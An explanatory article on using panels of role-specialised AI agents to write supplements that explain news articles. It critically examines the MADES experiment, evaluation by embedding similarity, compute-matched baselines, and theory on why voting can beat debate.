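# Using discussions among role-specialised AI agents to write explanations, and when it helps

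## How a panel of AI agents produces an explanation

A panel of AI agents is a set of copies of a language model that work on the same text, each in a different role, such as finance expert, lawyer or farmer. To explain a text such as a news article, the copies read it, exchange messages about the parts that a reader in each role would find unclear, and use those messages to write extra material for human readers. This is meant to help because most people know one field well but read about many, and writers do not easily notice what readers new to the subject will miss.

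A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can continue, answer or rewrite the text a user gives it. That text is the *prompt*, and one prompt together with its output is a *call*. Models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the cost of a call is usually measured in tokens. An *agent* is one running instance of a model with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation. *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (Becker, 2024) defines agents in nearly the same way, as "prompted instances" of a model that discuss a task.

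A *role prompt* is the part of an agent's instructions that tells it to act as a particular expert or reader. It does not change the underlying model. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that 81.5% of the set-ups ran every agent on the same model in at least one version. In such a panel, the "lawyer" and the "farmer" were trained on the same text and differ only in what their prompts lead them to emphasise.

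A *discussion* is any exchange in which agents read and answer each other's messages. A *round* is one pass in which every agent writes a message. The *synthesiser* is the agent or final step that turns everything the panel wrote into one text.

### Three steps and an example

The panel produces an explanation in three steps. It has to find the *comprehension gaps*, the things in a text that a reader from another field misunderstands or does not understand, and answer the questions these raise correctly. The synthesiser then has to write the *supplement*, the explanatory material that accompanies the original text. Any step can fail while the others succeed, and an experimenter can test each one separately. The experimenter can compare the panel's list of gaps with the questions real readers ask, check the answers against sources, or give two writers the same questions and answers and see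 whose supplement readers understand better.

Take an invented news item:

> From 1 January, importers must buy certificates for the carbon dioxide released in making the nitrogen fertiliser they bring into the country. The government wants to protect domestic producers, who already pay for their emissions. Traders expect the price farmers pay to rise by 8% before spring planting.

A finance agent, a law agent and a farming agent first each read it alone and output a question. The finance agent's question is how much fertiliser farmers can do without, since a seller can pass on a cost only if buyers keep buying. The law agent identifies the importer as the party who owes the charge, and its question is why farmers should then pay anything. The farming agent's question is about fertiliser that a farmer already has in the shed, or ordered in autumn for delivery in February.

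Each question goes to the agent whose role covers it. The farming agent replies that a crop short of nitrogen yields less in the same season, so farmers mostly keep buying. With that reply in view, the finance agent can answer the law agent: importers will be able to add most of the charge to their price, and domestic manufacturers, whose competitors have become dearer, have room to raise theirs. The law agent answers the farming agent that the charge follows the date of import. Stock in the shed escapes it. For the February delivery the importer owes the charge, and the contract decides whether the farmer ends up paying. Nothing in the article concerns contracts, so that last point comes from the model's general knowledge and needs checking. The synthesiser then writes:

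> The importer buys the certificates, but most of the cost will probably reach farmers. Crops short of nitrogen yield less in the same season, so farmers tend to keep buying when the price rises. Domestic manufacturers may raise their prices too. The charge doesn't apply to fertiliser that entered the country before 1 January. Farmers still waiting for an order should check whether the contract lets the seller add new charges.

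Now give one model the same article and one instruction: list what a finance specialist, a lawyer and a farmer would each miss, then write a short explanation covering those points. It might produce this:

> A carbon tariff is a charge on imports for the emissions released in producing them. Making nitrogen fertiliser uses a lot of natural gas, so the charge is large. Importers pay it first and will pass some of it on to farmers. The charge doesn't apply to fertiliser bought before January.

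This version explains why fertiliser has a carbon cost, a point none of the three agents raised. It also gets the cut-off wrong, because the charge depends on the date of import, not the date of purchase. Both outputs are invented, so they are not evidence about which method works better, but they do illustrate how discussion might help. The finance agent's answer depended on the farming agent's, and a list written in one go has no room for follow-up questions of that kind. But a user could also send the single model a second prompt asking for follow-ups. Much of the research on panels is about whether separate agents add anything that a second look by one model would not.

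### Four ways to arrange the roles

The tariff example follows the pattern of *questions and answers among experts*, in which agents with different roles question one another, each answers for its own field, and a last step writes up the record. Ouyang (2025) built the news system MADES on this pattern in *Can Memory-Augmented LLM Agents Aid Journalism in Interpreting and Framing News*.

In a *debate*, agents answer the same question, criticise each other's answers or defend opposing ones, and end with one answer. For the tariff item, a debate would start from a question like "Will farmers pay more?" and end with a verdict, which someone would still have to turn into an explanation. Motger and colleagues call a set-up a debate only if at least two agents discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes one agent reflecting on its own work and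 feedback that flows in one direction. Debating agents also risk *conformity*, the tendency to adopt the others' answer without a good reason.

*Independent experts plus a synthesiser* removes that risk, because the experts never see one another's output. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested a version with four roles. Two solvers try to answer the question, a fact extractor lists the key entities and constraints, and a skeptic points out pitfalls and other readings. An aggregator then combines the four outputs. The experts can't ask one another follow-up questions, so if the fact extractor's list would have changed the skeptic's objections, the aggregator has to notice that by itself.

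One model can also play every role. *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called Solo Performance Prompting, in which a single prompt tells the model to name the participants the task needs and write a contribution from each. The model then drafts an answer as the leader, an "AI Assistant", collects criticism from the other participants and revises, several times if necessary. Participants can be experts or members of the audience. For example, one of the prompt's two worked examples, a poem-writing task, includes a ten-year-old child. Because the model writes the whole conversation in one output, no participant can have information that the others lack.

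In the main test, GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, had to write a story that included the answers to ten trivia questions. The score was the share of correct answers that appeared in the story. Solo Performance Prompting scored 84.7%, against 77.0% for a plain request, 68.5% for a request to plan step by step, and 76.9% for a draft that the model had criticised and revised once. On logic puzzles it scored 68.3%, against 57.7% for the plain request and 65.8% for step-by-step reasoning. It had no advantage with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and Llama 2 often stopped after listing the participants.

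These figures measure only correct facts. Wang and colleagues chose that score because even people found it very hard to tell which story was better overall. Part of the gain may come from the instructions and two worked examples in the Solo Performance prompt, since the plain request contained only the task. The choice of roles may also matter. When the prompt fixed the participants as "AI Assistant" and "Expert", scores fell on all three tasks in the study, but that variant sometimes stopped before giving a final answer, which alone would lower its scores. Adding a detailed profile for each participant brought no improvement.

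### Origins and present uses

Programs have talked to each other for a long time, and Becker cites a conversation between ELIZA and PARRY, two early chatbots that played a therapist and a patient. Research on discussion among language models dates from 2023. That May, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) had copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and update their own. It reported more accurate answers than a single copy gave. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) appeared the same month and had agents argue "tit for tat" while a judge managed the exchange. Of the 141 studies that Motger and colleagues reviewed, 14 date from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, though their search ended in July 2025.

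By 2026, similar arrangements had reached ordinary software. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, describes two features of the company's research assistant. In Critique, one model drafts a report and another reviews and improves it. In Council, a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a full report, and a judge model summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each uniquely contributes. Council therefore uses independent experts and a synthesiser, but the experts are different models instead of different roles. Microsoft offers Council only to members of Frontier, its early-access programme.

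According to Google's *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook*, the software gives listeners the discussion itself by turning a user's documents into a conversation, critique or debate between two AI hosts. The user can adjust the level of expertise. In *Using an AI "Council" to Improve Reasoning, Verification, and Decision-Making*, a post that ChatGPT largely drafted, Toback (2026) of Duke University published a reusable prompt. It has one model play an analyst, a skeptic, an evidence checker, a student advocate, an implementation lead and a final synthesiser, and requires disagreements to come before the synthesis. Knight Lab's *Mirror* (2026), a Northwestern University project, comes closest to the search for comprehension gaps. It simulates how different audience groups might respond to a piece of journalism before publication.

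### What one model can do alone

A panel has to beat a *single-model baseline*, in which one model does the same task alone. The simplest baseline is one call with a short request. A stronger one is a single call with a detailed prompt that explains the task, sets the format of the answer and includes a worked example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, found that on reasoning questions, one agent with such a prompt nearly matched the best discussion method they tried. For the tariff item, a detailed prompt might name the three kinds of reader, ask for each one's most likely misunderstanding, and show a good supplement to some other article.

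In *self-revision* the model writes a draft, criticises it and tries to improve it, but this can make the answer worse. In Wang and colleagues' tests of Solo Performance Prompting, one cycle of self-revision cut GPT-4's score on a word-guessing game from 75.2% to 64.6%, because the model tended to change answers that were already good.

*Self-consistency* means asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) lists it with self-revision among the standard single-model techniques. It works when answers are short enough that matching ones can be counted. Two explanations written to supplement the same article will never match word for word, so the model instead writes several independent drafts, then reads them all in one more call and writes the final text.

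### Equal computation and equal length

Suppose a panel's supplement beats one written in a single call. The discussion may have helped, but the panel has also used far more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for how much more. With *K* agents and *T* rounds, where each agent rereads its prompt every round and, from the second round on, also reads the others' latest messages, one discussion uses as many tokens as

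*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

separate single calls, where *r* is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. Take three agents, two rounds, an article and instructions of 1,000 tokens, and messages of 500 tokens. Then *r* is one third and the formula gives 6 + 6 × ⅓ = 8. The discussion has used the tokens of eight single calls before the synthesiser starts. A *budget-matched baseline* is a single-model baseline with as much computation as the panel. For free-form text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends the independent drafts plus one call that reads them, at the same total number of tokens.

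He also says that a panel's win is evidence for discussion only if the baseline used at least as much computation as the panel, and that a tie or loss is evidence against it only if the baseline used no more. Beating a single call that used less computation therefore doesn't show whether discussion helps.

Multi-agent methods can use far more tokens than a single agent. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of prediction from clinical notes, reports about 1,900 tokens per note for a single agent, about 19,000 for self-consistency and 17,000 to 20,000 for structured multi-agent methods. Self-consistency barely improved on the single agent, while the multi-agent methods did clearly better with a similar number of tokens, so extra tokens alone do not explain their advantage. Whether token budgets are equal also depends on which tokens the researcher counts. Tran and Kiela hold constant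 only the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers, so they don't count the tokens agents use to read each other's messages.

Length also needs care, because a synthesiser with six messages to draw on may well write more than a model that has only the article. A 300-word supplement can cover more gaps than a 100-word one, but it takes longer to read and may impress raters simply because it is longer. If a study lets the panel write more than the single model, its result mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of extra text. Giving both the same word limit removes most of the problem.

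### Three meanings of "helps"

A supplement can help in three ways. It can be *more correct*, with fewer errors or more of the relevant facts. Checking this requires known answers or a comparison with sources. *People can rate it as more useful*, usually on a scale for qualities such as clarity or completeness. Many studies replace the people with an *AI judge*, a language model that scores or ranks texts. These studies need separate evidence that the model's scores agree with people's. Finally, the supplement can help *readers understand more*. Researchers can test this by giving one group the article alone and another the article with the supplement, then asking both groups the same questions.

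An explanation can do well on one of the three and badly on another. Suppose a supplement to the tariff item wrongly tells farmers, in clear and friendly prose, that anything they ordered before January is exempt from the charge. Readers may rate it highly and remember it well, but a farmer with a delivery due in February will plan for the wrong price. A paragraph copied from the regulation would be correct but might not help the same farmer decide what to do.

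## An experiment in which agents discussed news articles and wrote supplements

Ouyang's MADES is the closest real counterpart to the tariff example. Ouyang tested it by asking people questions about a news article. Readers with the MADES supplement answered 85.7% correctly, compared with 69.2% for readers with a supplement that GPT-4 wrote from a plain request and 64.5% for readers with only the article. The gap is large, but discussion is only one of several possible causes.

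### From a first reading to a supplement

The main set-up has four agents, experts in finance, law, agriculture and technology. A second set-up replaces them with readers from four age groups: 6–12, 12–18, 18–35 and over 35.

Each expert has a role prompt and three blocks of text that Ouyang calls memories, after the types of human memory that psychologists distinguish. *Semantic memory* covers general knowledge of the field. The finance agent's version lists markets, financial instruments, company accounts, macroeconomics and regulation. *Episodic memory* covers what happened in a particular article, who took part, what they announced and in what order. *Procedural memory* is a method for reading and discussing. The agent should skim the headline and the first and last paragraphs, separate claims from evidence, and ask a specific question when another agent's comment is unclear.

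The semantic memory may not add any knowledge. Many of its entries only describe the agent as having a competence, such as an "in-depth understanding of global financial markets", and the underlying model had already learned about markets. The procedural memory may matter more because it instructs the agent to look for gaps and ask about them, but one could give a single model the same instruction.

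Each agent first reads the article alone, writes down its interpretation and states what it is unsure about. The agents then discuss the article in rounds. In each round, every agent comments from its own field, answers questions from the others and asks new ones. After each round, the system writes a summary of what the agents agree on, what they have misunderstood and which questions remain open. When the rounds end, it writes the supplement from this record.

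Ouyang's appendix includes the agents' discussion of an article about the World Bank's plan to double its lending and investment in farming businesses to $9 billion a year by 2030. In its first comment, the finance agent said, "I lack an understanding of agriculture, technology, and law", and commented only on the finances. In the next round, it asked the law agent how contract and property law differ between countries, the agriculture agent how farmers would adapt to the new funding, and the technology agent how easily small farms could adopt digital tools. In the last round, it asked about data privacy and about affordable cybersecurity for small farms, and said it still didn't understand how the bank would allocate the money.

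The agents answered some of these questions. The law agent described general differences between common-law and civil-law countries, and the agriculture agent talked about diversifying crops and training farmers to use new technology. The technology agent gave no costs for cybersecurity, and no agent explained how the bank would allocate the money. Ouyang concluded that the agents "operated more in serial monologue than true dialogue", and that the process was better at finding where fields needed connecting than at connecting them.

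The supplement has the same strengths and weaknesses. It explains "climate-smart farming", a term that had come up as a gap, with examples such as crop rotation and drip irrigation. It contrasts a financier's view of the plan with a farmer's, and it ends with questions and answers from the discussion. Many of the answers are general. For example, the answer to how farmers will adjust is that they will probably move to more sustainable practices with the help of the funding. The finance agent's first reading mentioned plans to redirect part of the world's subsidies for fossil fuels, agriculture and fisheries, but the supplement's finance paragraph leaves out agriculture, which farmers would probably care about most.

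### The test with agents

Ouyang first tested the supplements on agents, using 5,000 news articles. An agent read an article alone, with a plain supplement by GPT-4, or with the discussion supplement, and then wrote a response. Ouyang measured the agent's understanding by how similar its response was to the original article.

To compute the similarity, Ouyang used an *embedding model*, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow. The *cosine similarity* of two texts with lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their arrows,

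cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and |*a*| is the length of the arrow. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts often score close to 0, though the usual range varies a lot between embedding models.

The table gives the average change in this score when an agent got a supplement in addition to the article.

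| Agent | Plain GPT-4 supplement | Discussion supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Finance expert | +0.021 | +0.116 |
| Law expert | +0.010 | +0.091 |
| Agriculture expert | +0.020 | +0.127 |
| Technology expert | −0.017 | +0.322 |
| Age 6–12 | +0.037 | +0.138 |
| Age 12–18 | +0.039 | +0.057 |
| Age 18–35 | +0.041 | +0.018 |
| Over 35 | +0.018 | +0.042 |

The discussion supplement did much better than the plain one for all four experts. Ouyang writes that it brought larger improvements in every age group, but for readers aged 18–35 the plain supplement's gain was more than twice the discussion supplement's. Ouyang reports that the gains from discussion are statistically significant for every agent. With thousands of articles, though, even a very small difference will pass a significance test, so the size of the gains matters more than the test.

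Ouyang also varied the number of rounds. The experts' scores rose most after the first round and flattened after about the third, so Ouyang suggests stopping there to save computation. These scores measure similarity to the article, so the finding applies to readers' understanding only if similarity is a good measure of it.

### Similarity to the article as a measure of understanding

The measure can reward repetition more than understanding. An agent that copied out the article would get a perfect score. In the tariff example, a farmer who understood the news might respond, "I'd better check what my contract says about the February delivery," but would score low because that sentence shares little with the article. A farmer who repeated that prices will rise by 8% before spring planting would score higher, even without understanding who pays.

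Ouyang split one article into finance, law, agriculture and technology sections. With the article alone, two agents scored lower than the finance agent on the section from their own field. The agriculture agent scored 0.46 on the agriculture section, its lowest score on any section, while the finance agent scored 0.75. The technology agent scored 0.18 on the technology section, while the finance and agriculture agents both scored 0.54. Ouyang nevertheless interprets the scores for this article as evidence that agents generally understand the section from their own field best.

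Even stranger, the finance agent's score on the law section fell from 0.75 to 0.07 when it read the plain supplement along with the article. Adding a few paragraphs to a text doesn't make a reader lose nearly all understanding of it. Several scores in this condition are also identical to four decimal places. The law and technology agents both scored 0.0488 on the finance section and 0.0748 on the agriculture section, and the finance and law agents both scored 0.1028 on the technology section.

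Two different responses would almost never get exactly the same score, so the agents with identical scores most likely wrote the same words, probably a stock sentence saying that the subject was outside their expertise. The role prompts told them to stay within their fields, and the finance agent's remark that it lacked an understanding of law is an example of following that instruction. If so, a score near zero means that an agent declined to comment, not that it failed to understand.

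This would also explain the most impressive gains. On the finance section, the technology agent scored 0.03 with the article alone and 0.89 with the discussion supplement, passing the finance agent's 0.82. The supplement connects each field to the others, so it gives every agent something to write about in its own field. An agent that had declined to comment then writes a full answer, and its score jumps. The technology agent had the largest average gain in the table and the lowest starting score on this article, 0.14 for the whole text. That fits the explanation, though only the agents' responses could confirm it.

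Even when an agent does answer, the score mostly reflects the answer's subject matter. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of the nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. Over a larger set of sentences, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77% of cases when it was very close to the original. When people had judged the original and the paraphrase to be only roughly similar, the negation scored higher about half the time.

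A wrong fact has a similarly small effect. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) made two versions of each of thousands of short texts: a near-copy with a single false detail, such as beryllium in place of magnesium, and a faithful rewrite in different words. A small embedding model placed the false near-copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.6% of cases. Part of this result comes from length, because the rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals and the model scored the longest ones lowest. Still, if an agent wrongly wrote that the importer's certificates cost farmers nothing, its text could lose very little similarity to the tariff article.

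The embedding model that MADES used, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, has the same weakness. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested whether similarity to a source document can reveal false answers. The false answers came from ChatGPT and contained subtle errors. With the cut-off set to catch about 95% of them, the method also flagged every correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, flagged only 7% of the correct answers but caught only 67% of the false ones. In a separate test, where the false answers were taken from other questions, Sinha's embedding-based detector separated true from false perfectly. Similarity can therefore detect off-topic responses but is poor at detecting errors in on-topic ones.

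*SEFORA* (2026), a study of feedback on student essays, compared automatic similarity scores for pairs of feedback comments with scores from human annotators. The same OpenAI model did best among the embedding methods, but its correlation with the annotators was moderate, at 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It reached that figure only when the researchers put a short description of the text type before each comment, and they still considered the figure too low for reliable evaluation.

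The length of a response can also affect its similarity score. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) tested this effect by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measuring how similar they were to one another. With one embedding model, the average similarity rose from 0.45 at ten words to 0.61 at 150 words. With another, it stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. The size of the effect for text-embedding-3-large is unknown, and MADES compares responses with an article, whereas Liu and Shu compared comments with one another. But an agent that reads a longer prompt may write a longer response, so a study that relies on similarity should check whether the extra length alone raises the score.

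The strongest evidence for the measure comes from memory research. In *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments*, Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) had 20 adults read three stories of about 1,500 words each and retell each one from memory in as much detail as they could. A language model split the stories into events, and the researchers measured how similar each retelling was to each event. The similarity scores gave a usable estimate of how much people recalled.

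Similarity to the source text is a better measure for retelling than for the MADES task. People retelling a story from memory have to remember it to produce a similar text, and the instruction to give every detail makes similarity the goal. The MADES agents had the article in their prompts, so they could repeat it without remembering or understanding it. Their instructions also pushed them to discuss one part of the article, so similarity to the whole article partly measures how well they followed those instructions.

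The agent test is also biased towards the discussion supplement, because the system wrote that supplement to answer questions from finance, law, agriculture and technology agents and then tested it on agents in the same four roles. The supplement may address those agents' confusions without addressing those of real people, and it is uncertain how well a model can play a reader who lacks knowledge that the model has.

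### The tests with people

The tests with people avoid these problems with similarity. They seem to have been added later, because the abstract of an earlier version, *Can Memory-Augmented Large Language Model Agents Help Journalism in News Interpretation*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports improved understanding in agents and mentions no human readers.

In the comprehension test, 60 people in three groups read the article alone, with the plain supplement or with the MADES supplement. The plain supplement raised the average score by 4.7 points over the article alone, and the MADES supplement raised it by 21.2 points. The 16.5-point difference between the two supplement groups is about 3.5 standard deviations. A *standard deviation* measures how much individual scores typically vary around their group's average, so with a gap this large, almost everyone with the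 MADES supplement scored higher than almost everyone with the plain one. Effects this large are very rare in research on reading and learning.

The gap looks so large partly because the scores within each group vary so little, by only about 5 points. That is hard to square with a quiz of ordinary length. Suppose every reader has the same probability *p* of getting each question right, and the quiz has *n* questions. Some readers will be luckier than others, and luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of

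√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For the article-only group, *p* is 0.645. With ten questions, luck alone would produce a spread of about 15 points. The quiz would need about 85 questions (0.645 × 0.355 / 0.052²) to bring the spread down to 5.2 points.

This calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. Questions of unequal difficulty reduce the spread, because nearly everyone gets the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. But a ten-question quiz would have a spread as low as 5 points only if almost all readers got nearly every question right or almost all got it wrong. Differences between readers increase the spread, since some know more about finance or farming than others. So either the quiz was very long, or unusually many of its questions were very easy or very hard, or the figures for the spread don't mean what they seem to. The appendices reproduce the agents' memories and the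 World Bank discussion, but not the quiz or its length.

One innocent possibility is that the figures are *standard errors*, which measure the uncertainty of a group's average and are much smaller than the spread between people. If each group had 20 members, a standard error of 5.2 points would mean a standard deviation of about 23 points, which is what chance alone would produce on a quiz of about four questions. The gap between the supplement groups would then be about 0.7 standard deviations, which is still sizeable, but 20 people per group would be barely enough to detect it.

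A much larger experiment suggests how big such gains usually are. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) gave 4,563 people either original texts or versions simplified by Google's Gemini model. Readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, against 44.3% for the originals. This gain of 3.9 points is close to the plain supplement's gain in Ouyang's test. The gain was largest for biomedical articles, at 14.6 points, still well below the 21.2 points for MADES. A supplement might reasonably do better than a simplified text because it can add information rather than only reword it, but a gain more than five times the average for simplification would still be surprising.

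Guidroz and colleagues also took precautions that a convincing test of supplements would need. They wrote their questions without seeing the simplified texts. Anyone who writes a quiz after reading a supplement is likely to ask about what it explains, and the group that read it will then do well even if they understand the rest of the article no better. They also excluded people educated in the subject of the texts, and tested some readers with the text in view and others without it. In pilot studies, they had found that long texts turned the task into a search for answers, and that many people's written answers were too short to show what they had understood.

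The participants gave 49,582 answers, or about eleven each. By the formula above, chance alone would give their individual scores a spread of about 15 points, three times the spread in Ouyang's groups.

In Ouyang's other test with people, three trained raters scored the quality of both kinds of supplement from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Using human raters avoids the unreliability of AI judges.

| Criterion | Plain GPT-4 supplement | MADES supplement | Difference |
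|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation and abstraction | 2.85 | 4.45 | 1.60 |
| Factual faithfulness | 3.50 | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Completeness | 3.80 | 4.65 | 0.85 |
| Coherence | 3.15 | 4.75 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.33 | 4.66 | 1.33 |

The MADES supplement won on every criterion, but completeness improved least, which is a little odd because the discussion is meant to find things that a single writer would miss. The largest gains were in how well the text summarised and how well it held together, and a single model can improve on both with a better prompt or a chance to revise. None of the four criteria measures whether the supplement would help a reader from another field, which is what MADES is for.

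### What the plain supplement lacked

If the 85.7% and the 4.66 are exactly right, they show that the MADES supplement is better than the plain one, but the two differ in much more than discussion.

GPT-4 wrote the plain supplement without knowing who the readers were, whereas the MADES agents had detailed descriptions of four kinds of reader and instructions to look for misunderstandings. A detailed prompt that named those readers might have closed much of the gap, but Ouyang didn't test one.

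MADES also used far more computation. With four agents, three rounds and messages as long as those in the earlier token example, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula gives the equivalent of 4 × 3 + 2 × 4 × 3 × ⅓ = 20 single calls, not counting the summaries or the supplement itself. The plain supplement seems to have come from one call, so it was not a budget-matched baseline.

The two supplements also seem to have differed in length. The MADES supplement for the World Bank article has an overview, sections on law and on climate-smart farming, a comparison of viewpoints, and questions and answers. The extra length could have raised both the quiz scores and the ratings.

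The experiment also didn't test any way of finding comprehension gaps other than discussion. The World Bank example suggests this is the most important omission. The agents were good at raising questions but poor at answering one another's, and raising questions doesn't require a conversation. Each agent already listed its doubts after reading the article alone, so a system could collect the four lists, answer the doubts and write the supplement without any discussion.

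An experiment could separate these explanations by adding one component at a time. Every supplement would have the same word limit, and all readers would take the same quiz, written by someone who had not seen any of the supplements.

| Who writes the supplement | What the step up from the row above measures |
|---|---|
| One model with a plain request, as in Ouyang's test | – |
| One model that knows the four kinds of reader and lists what each would misunderstand | Better instructions |
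| The same model with as many tokens as MADES, writing several drafts and merging them | Extra computation |
| Four role agents that work for three rounds without seeing one another's messages, plus a synthesiser | Separate roles |
| The full MADES discussion | Agents reading and answering one another |

The agents in the fourth row use fewer tokens because they don't read one another's messages. Letting each write an extra draft would make up the difference. Only the comparison between the fourth and fifth rows isolates the effect of discussion. Ouyang's experiment compared the first row with the last, so it measured the combined effect of all four steps.

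Such an experiment would also need more readers. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups takes about 16 × (*s*/*d*)² people in each, where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *d* is the difference. If discussion adds 4 points, roughly what simplification added in the Google experiment, and the standard deviation is 15 points, each group needs about 225 people. With 20 per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points or more.

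## Theoretical reasons to expect discussion to help or hurt

We can use theory to work out where any gain from agents answering one another would have to come from, and when discussion is likely to make a text worse, but not to settle whether there is a gain.

### The case for discussion, premise by premise

The case for a panel has four premises: agents with different roles notice different gaps, their questions expose those gaps, other agents' answers fill them, and criticism removes errors. All four are plausible for a panel of people. For example, a farmer knows when fertiliser orders arrive and a lawyer knows who owes an import charge, so each can learn from the other by asking.

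Copies of one model that read the same article have no such knowledge to exchange. Their role prompts still change what they emphasise, so the premise about noticing gaps partly holds. Questions can also help, because a model generates each word based on the text so far, and a question makes an answer to it more likely. But a single model given a list of roles could write the same questions and then answer them.

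Sharing a model does more damage to the premise about answers. If the model never learned how the World Bank will allocate its money, a role prompt can't supply that fact, and in Ouyang's discussion nobody answered the finance agent's question about it. Sharing a model also weakens the premise about criticism, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Even different models share many errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites research on 71 models in which two models that were both wrong on a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

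Pavlíček and colleagues tested roles that all read the same evidence, so a role could add judgement but no information. For each of 300 claims, one agent proposed quotations to support a verdict and another looked for counter-evidence. An auditor then judged each quotation without knowing what it was meant to prove, and a program derived the verdict. A small model got 186 claims right after reading the evidence once. Replacing its verdict with the roles' verdict whenever they reached one raised this to 195. A majority vote over five readings by the same small model, without any roles, got 196 right at a similar cost. Using an auditor from a different family of models didn't make the roles' verdicts more reliable.

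### Debate as a martingale

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) also report the strength of simple voting as their main finding, and they offer a mathematical explanation for it. In their model, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a *martingale*, a quantity that moves at random but whose expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is one example, because each bet leaves the gambler richer or poorer but the average change is zero.

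One can picture an agent's belief as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a colour at random. When it reads another agent's answer, it adds a ball of that colour. Suppose the urn holds ten balls, six of them for the correct answer, so the agent is right with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief. On average three are correct, which gives 9 correct balls out of 15, or 0.6 again. If all five happen to be correct, the belief rises to 11/15, or 0.73. If all five are wrong, it falls to 6/15, or 0.4. In general, with *A* balls in the urn, belief *p* and *n* answers read, the expected new belief is

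(*pA* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*.

During debate, some agents correct their errors and others abandon correct answers, and the two effects cancel on average. By contrast, if five agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. Debate makes the agents' answers more alike, so a vote taken afterwards combines less independent opinions than one taken before.

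The result depends on several assumptions:

- The question has a fixed set of possible answers, and exactly one is correct.
- An agent takes in only which answer each of the others gave, and every answer has the same weight. A good argument therefore counts for no more than a bad one.
- An agent's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. This holds for identical agents that all read one another. It can fail if each agent reads only some of the others, or if the agents start with different beliefs.

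Role prompts may give agents different starting beliefs, but that alone doesn't make debate improve accuracy. Choi and colleagues show that if all agents read one another and hold their beliefs equally firmly, the panel's overall belief is still a martingale, so debate isn't expected to shift it in either direction.

The weakest assumption is that agents ignore the quality of arguments. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for an agent's own critique of what it reads. If that critique tends to favour the truth, belief in the correct answer rises on average. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets a similar rise by letting agents state their confidence, provided that confident agents are right more often. In that analysis, more varied starting answers also help, but they do so by improving the panel's chances before the debate begins. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided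 Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside a theory in which one correct answer in the pool is enough to raise expected accuracy in the next round. The two make different assumptions about whether an agent can recognise a better answer when it reads one, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### Separating the vote from the debate

Choi and colleagues tested the theory by comparing a vote on five agents' first answers with a vote after the same agents had debated. They used two small models and seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy in the version where every agent read all the others' answers.

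| Method | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting's advantage over debate varies by subject. With Qwen, voting without debate scored 99% on arithmetic, compared with 76% after two rounds of debate, but debate scored one to three points higher on medicine and common sense. In checks with a larger Qwen model and with GPT-4, voting scored about the same as debate.

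Another test gave the agents different roles. On school mathematics, a team of an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer scored 93.7% by voting and at most 89.0% by debating. On medicine, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored slightly higher by debating (84.2%) than by voting (82.4%).

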